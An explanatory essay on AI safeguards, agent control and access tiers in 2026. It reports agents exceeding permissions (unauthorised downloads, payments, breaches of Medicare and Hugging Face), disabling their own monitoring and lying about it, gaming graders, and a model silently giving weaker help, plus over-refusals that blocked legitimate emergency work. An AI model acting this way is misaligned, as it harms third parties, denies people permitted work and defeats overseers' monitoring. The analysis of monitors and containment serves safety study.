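The clearest gain is that the final system needs less extra computation. If the previous version still added about 23.7%, the final system would add less than 1%. The refusal rate fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the new design explains less of that drop than it appears to, because the previous version's rate was only 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues ran it again.

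The evidence for better protection is weaker. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. At the previous version's rate, they would have expected to find between three and four, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. No attack answered all eight questions in that much detail. Such tests can show that a safeguard is hard to break but not that it is unbreakable, and experts outside the reward programme did defeat the version with two language models in sequence, after considerable effort.

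Developers can stop more harmful requests if they accept more false alarms. Anthropic set the screens for Claude Fable 5, its model for the general public, to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. Bansal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* explains that flagged requests go to a weaker model, so the user usually still gets an answer. Independent testers had trouble evaluating Fable 5 because the weaker model took over on 100% of one programming test, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. Anthropic later reduced false alarms on biology questions by 85%, according to 0dev's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biosecurity Guardrails, Reducing False Positives by 85%*.

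### When is a false alarm worth its price?

An example with invented numbers shows why even an accurate screen mostly stops honest people. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is malicious, and that a screen catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the others. Out of a million requests:

| | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 malicious requests | 95 | 5 |
| 999,900 honest requests | about 5,000 | about 994,900 |

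For every malicious request that the screen stops, it blocks about 53 honest ones. If D is the average harm prevented by stopping a malicious request and C is the average cost of a false refusal, the screen is worth having when

95 × D > 5,000 × C,

or when D is more than about 53 times C. If a false refusal wastes $2 worth of someone's time, D has to exceed about $105.

A screen against biological weapons could easily meet this condition. Even if each malicious request had only a one-in-a-million chance of leading to an outbreak that cost $10 billion, D would be $10,000. A screen against fraudulent emails might not meet it, because D counts only the harm that a refusal prevents, and many criminals could write the email themselves. The answer also depends on who gets blocked. If a false refusal delays a patient's treatment and costs $500 on average, D has to exceed about $26,000, and the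 screen against biological weapons, with a D of $10,000, would no longer be worthwhile.

False refusals affect some users more than others. Suppose 10,000 of the million requests are honest questions about infectious diseases, and all 5,000 false refusals are among them. The average user would hardly notice the screen, but researchers in that field would have half their questions refused. A screen with an overall false refusal rate of 0.5% can therefore make the model almost useless for a few professions. Sending blocked requests to a weaker model lowers C, but least for the researchers who needed the stronger model.

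The 95% figure may also overstate the protection. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer can suspend accounts that the screen keeps flagging, but some of those accounts will again belong to honest specialists.

### Why biology is easier to separate than cybersecurity

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in only a small share of a model's training texts. Much of the hazardous knowledge in biology is of this kind. A doctor who asks which drug suits a patient with failing kidneys doesn't need to know how to make a virus spread more easily, and neither do most biologists. A developer can remove that knowledge, or screen for it, and leave most medical knowledge intact. This mainly hinders the few researchers who study dangerous viruses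 to make vaccines and treatments.

In cybersecurity, finding a flaw is the first step in both fixing and exploiting it. A model that can't find a hole in a firm's payment software can't help the firm close it. A model can also learn to notice mistakes in programs from ordinary code, not just from a small set of hazardous texts, so a filter that removed this skill would have to remove much of the training data on programming. Roland and colleagues' cybersecurity module doesn't disprove this, because it learned from cybersecurity research papers while ordinary code trained the shared part of the network. They also measured only how well the model predicted such papers, not whether it could still find flaws.

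A filter can let a model write a fix for a security flaw and block it from writing a working attack, but a skilled thief can often work out the attack from the fix. Blocking the search for flaws as well protects against the thief, but the firm then has to find the flaw without the model.

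## What changes when the system can act as well as answer?

An AI system that only answers questions can find a flaw in a firm's payment software, but the firm's engineers have to fix it. An *agent*, an AI system that carries out steps itself, can also write the fix, test it and install it. This is faster, mainly because fewer decisions have to wait for a person.

Suppose a repair takes an agent 40 steps of one minute each, and an engineer needs five minutes to approve a step. If the engineer approves every step, a repair takes 40 × 6 = 240 minutes, and the firm can complete two repairs in an eight-hour day. If the engineer checks only the finished repair, it takes 40 + 5 = 45 minutes, and the firm can complete ten.

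Now suppose that one step in 1,000 does damage, such as deleting customers' records, and that an engineer who approves every step stops nine in ten of these. The expected number of damaging steps per day is

repairs × steps per repair × chance of damage × share that get through.

With approval of every step, the expected damage is 2 × 40 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.008. Without it, the expected damage is 10 × 40 × 0.001 × 1 = 0.4. The last factor rises from 0.1 to 1 because a check at the end comes after the damage. The firm gets five times as many repairs and fifty times as much damage.

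This may still be worthwhile. If a repair is worth $1,000, the eight extra repairs outweigh the extra damage as long as a damaging step costs less than about $20,000. But the firm may count only the damage it has to pay for. If the agent deletes another company's records, the firm can gain even when the other company loses more.

### What each permission adds

An agent can do only what its tools and permissions let it do, and each permission makes it both more useful and more dangerous. A hospital might consider four of them:

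| Permission | What the hospital gains | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Read files | The agent finds a patient's past drug reactions by itself | Private records |
| Run code | It tests a dosing calculation instead of only proposing one | The machines that run the code and whatever they connect to |
| Use the internet | It looks up the latest safety warnings | Other people's systems |
| Spend money | It reorders a drug before stocks run out | The hospital's budget |

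Some dangers appear only when an agent has two permissions at once. For example, an agent can leak patient records online if it can both read them and use the internet, but not if it has only one of those permissions.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) places the model Astra at the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity because, "with the right tools and access", it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Without those tools, Astra would be less dangerous but also less useful to a firm that wanted its software repaired.

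### Tools or agents?

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that AI developers could build tools instead of agents. *Tools versus agents* (2012), a reply by Armstrong, who did some of the early work on oracles, quotes Karnofsky's definitions. Both kinds of system use a set of data to calculate which action would maximise some quantity. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool explains it to people, along with its likely effects and the alternatives, and lets them decide. If someone asked a tool how to prevent human suffering, its list might include both killing everybody and curing all diseases, and people would choose the cure.

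Armstrong replied that this only moves the danger into the explanation. A real plan would consist of steps like funding one laboratory, emailing one politician and typing a long series of commands, with nothing labelled "kill all humans". People would depend on the system's summary to know what the steps would lead to. They couldn't ask for several summaries and pick the most accurate, because they wouldn't know what the summaries described. He concluded that the ability to summarise well was "nearly the entirety of the problem".

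He also argued that a tool would favour plans that people would not want to stop. If a plan visibly starts with a murder, people will abandon it, so it won't achieve its goal and the tool will rank it low. A harmful plan can rank high only if it stays attractive until it is too late to stop. Since the tool is one of the most powerful means available, the plans it ranks highest would also tend to involve using it more or removing its restrictions.

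Readers of the essay objected that this argument depends on how the system scores a plan. A tool asked about bridges could rank designs by how sturdy each bridge would be if built, without considering how people would react to the list. That scoring would not reward making the plans attractive. Another reader suspected that Karnofsky had in mind a less powerful system whose reasoning people could inspect. These replies answer the point about seductive plans better than the point about summaries, because an honest ranking is of little use if nobody understands the plans.

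Armstrong accepted that tools work well for finding a route between two towns, but he thought an agent would be "much more useful" for plans that involve research and experiments. The essayist Gwern Branwen extended this point to competition in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), arguing that a business whose system acts by itself will outpace one whose system waits for approval. An agent can also choose its own experiments and data, which helps it learn faster. Gwern therefore expected agents to displace tools even if tools were safer.

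Events have largely supported his view of usefulness. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that can work alone for very long periods. The model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be one unit apart. OpenAI adds that such models' persistence makes them useful but also gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

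The outcome of the competition also depends on who pays for the damage. If the firm in the repair example had to pay $30,000 for every damaging step, it would do better to approve each step, even though that would limit it to two repairs a day.

### A system without aims of its own

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) revived the case for systems that do not act in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They proposed a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict without aims of its own. One part would generate theories that could account for the data. Another would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities that reflected its uncertainty about which theory was right. LawZero's later work on restricting how a system learns develops this proposal.

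Gwern's argument applies here too, since customers may prefer a system that does the work to one that only explains it. As part of their answer, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose using the Scientist AI as a guard for agents. Before an agent takes a step, the guard estimates the probability that the step will cause harm, and blocks it if the probability is too high.

In the repair example, an agent that works without approvals takes 400 steps a day. Suppose a guard stops nine in ten of the damaging steps and wrongly stops 1% of the others, and an engineer spends five minutes on each stopped step. The expected number of damaging steps falls from 0.4 to 0.04 a day. The engineer reviews about four stopped steps a day, which takes about 20 minutes, and the firm still gets its ten repairs.

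That calculation assumes that the guard understands what the agent is doing. A guard that is weaker than the agent may miss harm that comes from a long series of innocent-looking steps. Someone also has to define harm well enough for the guard to estimate it. Another objection is that anyone with unrestricted use of a good predictor can build an agent from it. Although the predictor has no aims of its own, a short program could repeatedly query it for the step most likely to achieve the user's goal and carry out that step.

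### What agents did in 2026

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents had misbehaved. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that most of them happened in May or June but the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one June case, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission. In another, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, and OpenAI found out in September. A spending limit would not have prevented the payment, because the money belonged to someone else.

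In both cases, the model's written reasoning included doubts about whether the step was ethical. Karnofsky's defenders wanted this kind of transparency, but it prevents harm only if somebody reads the reasoning in time.

Also in June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

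On October 20, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026) reports that the company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. These cases are more worrying than an unauthorised payment because a company with weakened monitoring may not notice the next incident.

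The best-known incident is the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that models under test compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's own research infrastructure, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access.

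OpenAI's published list is also incomplete. *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (MacDonald, 2026) describes a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident the company had not disclosed. California's complaint against OpenAI states that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches* (Focal News, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI had disclosed only 28 of these. Outsiders can't calculate a failure rate from such counts without knowing the number of test runs.

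In the cases described so far, the agents seem to have been pursuing tasks that people had set rather than hostile plans of their own. Forlini quotes a possible explanation from Yoshua Bengio, who leads the Scientist AI work. If an automated scoring program doesn't detect cheating, it rewards the cheating like any other success, so training makes cheating more likely.

Suppose an agent can solve a hard task honestly 10% of the time, and cheating works unless the scorer catches it, which it does half the time. If a success scores 1 and anything else scores 0, cheating averages 0.5 and honest work averages 0.1. For honest work to score higher on average, the developer must either catch more than 90% of the cheating or impose a penalty of more than 0.8 each time it catches some. OpenAI's automated grader was not that reliable in the hospital-bed case, where it marked some of the agent's answers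 wrong and others right. In the most recent of the 19 cases, on October 6, the misbehaving model was itself a grader, and it tried to submit fraudulent reports on an evaluation.

### What containment costs

OpenAI responded with restrictions that made its research slower and more expensive. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its training, the company's first over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that securing its research systems brought "great cost and delays". The company gave no dollar figure. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when the pause ended.

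OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models a second time, from September 20 to October 1. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the pause began after monitors detected a research model gaining limited internet access. The rules now in force appear in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. The table compares the main restrictions with their costs, using a monitoring estimate from August.

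| Restriction | Risk it reduces | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No live internet during frontier training | A model in training reaches other people's systems | Probably less practice with live websites |
| Monitoring of all activity by the most capable research models | Misbehaviour goes unnoticed for months | Roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use |
| A central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order | A harmful run continues after someone notices it | Research also stops if the central system fails |
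| A safety review before staff use and again before release | An unsafe model reaches more people and systems | Slower releases |

Screening answers probably adds less than 1% to computing costs in Anthropic's latest system, and monitoring agents seems to cost far more. The two companies' figures aren't strictly comparable, but a difference of this kind is to be expected because a monitor has to follow an agent's whole sequence of steps. Each step may look acceptable even when the sequence is not.

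In return, OpenAI should notice trouble much sooner. Under its August rules, it aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging something. For the most serious alerts, staff had to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. By comparison, the attack on Hugging Face lasted about 60 hours. The system now pauses the work automatically if a research model reaches the internet.

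These times start only when a monitor notices a problem, and the monitors are largely AI systems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, testified to Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems, or on written instructions to the model, to keep models under control during tests (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI doesn't claim that its isolated test environments are impossible to breach.

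In September, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over security concerns. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to balance that ability against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. The delay meant that customers had to wait for the same persistence that worried the company.

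It is harder to say when such a pause should end. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a forum essay, reports a literature search that found neither numbers nor a solid framework for what must be true before a developer resumes. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier training run of this kind continues. The company says it is still working towards a full safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation.

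### Why keeping outsiders out does not protect the operators

A model that passes OpenAI's research review goes first to the company's own staff, who can use it with access to the internet and company systems. This gives the company a chance to find problems while few people have the model. When staff tried the long-running model that had disproved the Erdős conjecture, they saw failures that earlier testing had missed. OpenAI withdrew access, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and restored limited access some weeks later. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity.

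But this order also exposes the developer to the strongest models first, and with fewer safeguards during research. California alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes protections while it trains and experiments with models. OpenAI says it reduced safeguards in its security evaluations to test the full risk. Some exposure is unavoidable, because nobody can measure what an unprotected model can do without running one. California's complaint describes an attack in which OpenAI's own agents gained administrator-level access to critical company systems.

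Suppose insiders run a model n times and outsiders run it N times. Let h be the expected damage per run that the agent causes against its operator's wishes, and m the expected damage per run from misuse by outsiders. Leaving aside misuse by staff,

expected harm = n × h + N × (h + m).

A developer that shuts outsiders out prevents all the misuse, but the system can still cause harm in the company's own runs without anyone misusing it. If those runs have weaker safeguards than customers' runs, the harm per run is greater. Vetting outsiders reduces only the misuse. Some of the remaining damage also falls on people who never use the model, as it did at Hugging Face.

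OpenAI has only gradually extended its rules to cover this. Its *Preparedness Framework* of 2025 required safeguards before deployment for models at the "High" level of danger, but required them during development only for models at the "Critical" level. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 applied to externally deployed models, and to internal use only "in some cases". The November rules also require a review before staff use a model.

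Outsiders still have few ways to check how well this works. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would give outside safety researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot programme appears much more restrictive.

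## Who can be given access, and on what terms?

After testing a model on its own staff, a developer has to decide who else may use it. Most of the vocabulary for this decision comes from two papers. Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) described arrangements in which people use a model, usually over the internet, while the developer keeps the model itself and limits what they can do with it. Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) replaced the choice between "open" and "closed" with six levels, from models that only the developer can use to models that the developer publishes in full.

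*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, proposed "differential access" to AI abilities in computer security. Developers would promote access to low-risk abilities, manage access to riskier ones and deny access to the most dangerous by default, while giving defenders priority at every level. In 2026, developers and the US government tried nearly every level of access between secrecy and publication.

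### Use inside the developer only

In the most closed design, only the developer's staff can send requests to the model. This prevents misuse by outsiders unless someone steals the model. It doesn't prevent deception or error, because the staff still act on the model's answers. The developer can open the model to others later, but until then the hospital and the software firm get no direct benefit from it.

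Waiting can also hurt defenders. Suppose that in six months a rival will release an equally strong model without effective safeguards. If the developer keeps its own model in-house for the first four months, defenders have only two months to use it to repair their software before the rival's release.

Anthropic faced this choice in March 2026 with its unreleased model Mythos. Fortune (2026) reports that a draft blog post, which the company had accidentally published, described Mythos as far ahead of any other model in computer security and predicted a wave of models that would outpace defenders. A few weeks later, Anthropic gave selected outsiders access to the model.

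### A few named partners

In this design, the developer chooses which organisations get the model and sets the terms by contract. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced such a programme on April 7. Eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, received access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could look for flaws in their own systems, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. In June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. It estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack on that partner alone could affect more than 100 million people.

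A short list makes misuse less likely, because each partner has a reputation to lose and the newer ones must meet security requirements first. The protection weakens as the list grows. Suppose each partner has a 1% chance per year that an employee or intruder abuses its access. The chance of at least one case a year among n partners is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 40% for 50 partners and 87% for 200. Anthropic can cut off a partner at any time, but it can't take back what the partner has already learned.

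Organisations without access have to rely on the partners. A hospital benefits if the maker of its software is a partner and releases fixes, but the hospital can't search its own systems with the AI. It also needs the partners to be free to share what they find. Quartz (2026) reports that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, objected to contracts that stop an organisation from warning others about urgent cyber risks.

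Google also restricted its strongest model. On September 30 it withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public "for now", according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The evaluation firm Artificial Analysis had results for Argon by late October, so at least some outsiders could test it.

### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

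Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and published the results. The model rated 6,202 of its findings as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real flaws, of which 1,094 were serious. By then, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the people who maintain the software, and they had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down to give them more time to write fixes.

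Anthropic expected many more repairs soon because most of its reports were less than 90 days old, but its public list of findings shows few new repairs. According to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a security firm that tracks the project, the list grew from 26,153 findings on September 8 to 37,966 on November 2, while the number marked as fixed rose only from 202 to 217.

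These figures understate the repairs. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, twice the number listed as fixed, and maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it. About 1,700 findings were also duplicates. VulnCheck says this is because other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. If so, some duplicates are repaired flaws, but they also show that outsiders can discover the same flaws without Anthropic's findings.

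The figures still point to a real difference between volunteers and companies with security staff. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning product for business customers, its users repaired over 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code. Open-source maintainers fit this work around other commitments, and some of it is wasted. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Anthropic sent 45 findings to the maintainer of curl, the heavily audited software in which Mythos Preview had earlier found little. Of the 34 findings the maintainer had analysed by early November, 19 were not flaws and six were minor.

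In October, Anthropic began letting maintainers request scans and sort the results themselves, because its staff had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. This removes one bottleneck by shifting work from Anthropic's staff to volunteer maintainers.

VulnCheck also sees it as a sign of hype that attackers have used only two of the 442 published flaws traced to Anthropic. This is weak evidence, because a programme that kept the model away from attackers while defenders made repairs would produce the same result. The rate, about 0.5%, is also fairly ordinary. *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026) compares 248,176 published flaws with a US government list of 1,656 that attackers have used, which is about 0.7%.

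A better complaint is that outsiders can't check Anthropic's larger claims. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) calls the withholding of details "a big problem". By October, Anthropic was reporting at least 129,000 verified flaws from April to July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). That number comes from a survey of some partners and counts flaws found rather than repaired.

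### Vetted access for a profession

In a vetted programme, anyone in a certain line of work can apply, and the developer removes some safeguards for those who pass its checks. Anthropic runs one called the Cyber Verification Program, which the security company ArmorCode joined in August. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* that Anthropic reviews the applications itself and blocks prohibited uses for all members.

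In October the programme split into three tiers. Anthropic tested the safeguards in two of them with Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 cybersecurity tasks.

| Access | Work it is meant for | Tasks blocked, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| No verification | Ordinary use | 50 |
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | 46 |
| Red Team Access | The same, plus simulated attacks with the owner's permission | 0 |

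The third tier, Specialized Access, has the fewest safeguards. Anthropic moved the Project Glasswing partners into it, so a programme for named partners has become the top tier of a vetted-access programme.

With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 of the 50 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards. On tasks like these, the safeguards give no protection at that access level, so Anthropic depends on admitting the right people and noticing if they misuse the model.

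Vetting mistakes can exclude honest people and admit criminals. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 people apply, 100 of whom are criminals, and the check accepts 90% of the honest applicants and 5% of the criminals. The programme then admits 8,910 honest people and five criminals, and turns away 990 honest people. If each criminal does $1 million of harm, the honest members must gain at least about $560 each on average for the programme to be worthwhile.

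A stricter check might accept 70% of the honest applicants and 1% of the criminals. It would keep out four more criminals and 1,980 more honest people. With the same harm per criminal, the stricter check is better only if those additional honest people would have gained less than about $2,000 each.

A criminal who passes vetting is more dangerous than one who gets a request past a public screening model, because the vetted account continues to have fewer safeguards. The developer can limit the damage by monitoring accounts and periodically rechecking members. A thief may also take over an honest member's account, which checking the original application would not reveal.

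Some honest people are probably more likely than others to fail to qualify for access. A large security firm can easily document what it does, but a volunteer who maintains a widely used program in the evenings may have no employer to vouch for the work, even though hospitals and banks depend on the program.

### When a government approves the users

In June 2026, the US government set a condition on access that Anthropic couldn't check. On June 9, the company had released Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with some safeguards removed, for a small group of defenders. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), an order on June 12 barred all foreign nationals from both versions, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real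 time, so it shut off both versions for everyone.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig writes in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that developers may now need controls that check users' nationality. Such controls would have let Americans keep using the models in June. But even a perfect check would have excluded foreign hospitals and admitted American criminals, because nationality is a poor guide to intent.

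On June 26, the government let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers, as AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports. Mythos 5 came back before the version with more safeguards, which is understandable because officials can review a short list of known organisations more easily than they can review the public.

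The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access to both versions returned the next day. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Anthropic promised in exchange to actively search for and address security problems, help write standards for later models, and tell the government about malicious use. 9to5Google reports that Anthropic also trained a new screening model to block the technique that had apparently prompted the order.

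The security expert Alex Stamos thought the order had no factual basis. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports that he reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, a major backer of Anthropic, and found no risk that other public models, including Chinese ones, did not also pose. Anthropic gave a similar account. It understood the technique to be asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had revealed a few minor flaws that were already known, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find them.

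If that is right, Fable gave attackers almost no extra help in the demonstration. A defender of the order could reply that a technique shown on easy flaws may also work on hard ones. Anthropic answers that testers spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a method that broadly unlocked its cyber abilities, though the company expects someone to find one eventually. The government gave no details of its concern in its letter, so outsiders can't tell whether officials knew of something worse.

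OpenAI went through a milder version of the same process. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers whom the Trump administration had approved. The company complied but said it didn't want government approval to become "the long-term default". It expected to release Sol more widely within weeks, and by September Sol was its main model.

One reply to OpenAI is that a developer earns money from a wide release and may know less than a government does about hostile states. Anthropic partly agrees. It thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. An executive order that President Trump signed in June set up a voluntary review of up to 30 days before release. Officials had not fully worked out the procedure when they approved Sol's first customers.

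### Public access with safeguards

In a public release, anyone can use the model, but safeguards block some requests or send them to a weaker model. Nachez explains in *Same model, different safeguards* that Fable 5's safeguards are a layer of settings that Anthropic applies while the model runs, separate from its weights. This lets the company adjust them quickly, but anyone who stole the weights would get the model without them. Anthropic tightened the safeguards in June to end the export controls and loosened them in September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could then expect about 60% fewer interruptions over cybersecurity.

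Users also need to know when a safeguard has changed their answer, because otherwise they may mistake a weaker answer for the model's best work. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 at launch deliberately gave weaker help with some AI research without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic made it refuse openly or pass the request to a weaker model, and tell the user either way.

The terms of access can also reduce honest users' privacy. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate attacks on its safeguards. A hospital that isn't allowed to leave patient records with an outside company for that long can't use the model with those records.

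A developer can also release a model widely but restrict its most dangerous abilities to selected users. OpenAI did this with Astra, its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Fried, 2026) reported on September 1 that only a small group of testers would get the strongest cyber features. The group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026).

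In one cybersecurity test, Astra refused 91.5% of inappropriate requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI conceded that its safeguards might also stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. OpenAI has since gone ahead with the public release and brought out newer versions. It planned to widen access to the reserved features gradually once it was confident that Astra would help defenders more than attackers.

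A false refusal can come during an emergency. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to respond. Forlini reports that the models refused, so Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open model. A vetted account might have prevented the refusal, but only if Hugging Face had applied for one before the attack.

A developer can also give people the results of a model's work without letting them prompt it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products in which Mythos 5 scans a customer's code in the background and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer can't ask it to write an attack. This lets many more firms benefit from the restricted model.

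The scans are meant for code that the customer owns, but ownership of open-source software is hard to verify. In the example at the start, the thief could download the same free payment software as the firm and submit it as his own unless the provider caught him.

### Open weights

Releasing a model's weights openly does nothing to prevent misuse, because anyone can remove the safeguards. But it preserves more of the model's usefulness than any other design. A hospital can run the model on its own machines without sending patient records anywhere, and researchers can examine its workings for signs of deception. Users also depend less on the developer, because nobody can switch the model off for everyone overnight, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

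The lack of an off switch is also the main argument against publishing a model's weights. Suppose that a model brings its users $10 million a month, but there is a 2% chance that it will prove dangerous and cause $50 million of harm a month for five years. If the developer has published the weights, it can't stop the harm, and the expected loss is 0.02 × $3 billion, or $60 million. If further tests would show whether the model is dangerous, it is worth waiting up to six months for them.

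Now suppose the developer runs the model on its own machines and can withdraw it within a month of the first harm. The expected loss is then only 0.02 × $50 million, or $1 million, so the developer should release the model immediately. This conclusion assumes that the harm builds up gradually. If a single misuse could start an epidemic, withdrawing the model afterwards would achieve very little.

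### The five designs compared

Access designs differ mainly in how they deal with misuse and in what honest users lose. None of them makes a model more honest or accurate. A closed design reduces the number of people who act on the model's mistakes, but also the number who could notice them.

| Design | Harm it reduces most | Usefulness it gives up | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
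| Inside the developer only | Misuse by outsiders | All direct use by others, and preparation time for defenders | Yes, by opening the model later |
| A few named partners | Misuse, as long as the list is short | Use by everyone the developer didn't choose | Yes, but partners keep what they have learned |
| Vetted access for a profession | Misuse by people who fail the check | Use by honest people who can't prove their purpose | Yes, one account at a time |
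| Public access with safeguards | Misuse that the safeguards recognise | Much dual-use work, and harmless requests that look suspicious | Yes, within hours, except for answers already given |
| Open weights | Dependence on the developer | Very little | No |

### How much time a restriction buys

A restriction protects people only until attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere. Defenders' head start is therefore

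head start = date when attackers get a comparable model − date when defenders get theirs.

Attackers can get a comparable model as soon as the fastest other supplier releases one, so the developer that imposed the restriction doesn't control that date. For example, if an open model will catch up in seven months and a careless rival in five, attackers will have the capability in five months. Defenders who get the restricted model after one month then have a four-month head start.

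Most estimates put the delay at less than a year. The Singapore Consensus estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months, and the British government puts the gap at 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to match Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

The head start may be shorter than a comparison of models alone would suggest. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI*, an essay from June, points out that much of an agent's ability comes from its harness, the ordinary software that connects a model to tools and directs its work. Schneier reports that a company in Prague reproduced Mythos's few verifiable results with a smaller, cheaper model and a more sophisticated harness. A British group also found that an OpenAI model already open to the public was just as powerful.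 Improving a harness doesn't require a large data centre, so attackers with a weaker model can use a better harness to catch up sooner.

Schneier concludes that the problem is the general growth of AI abilities, not any one model, and that a ban can at best delay it briefly. He thinks a delay could be useful if the world used it to agree on a response, but he sees no institution that could organise one.

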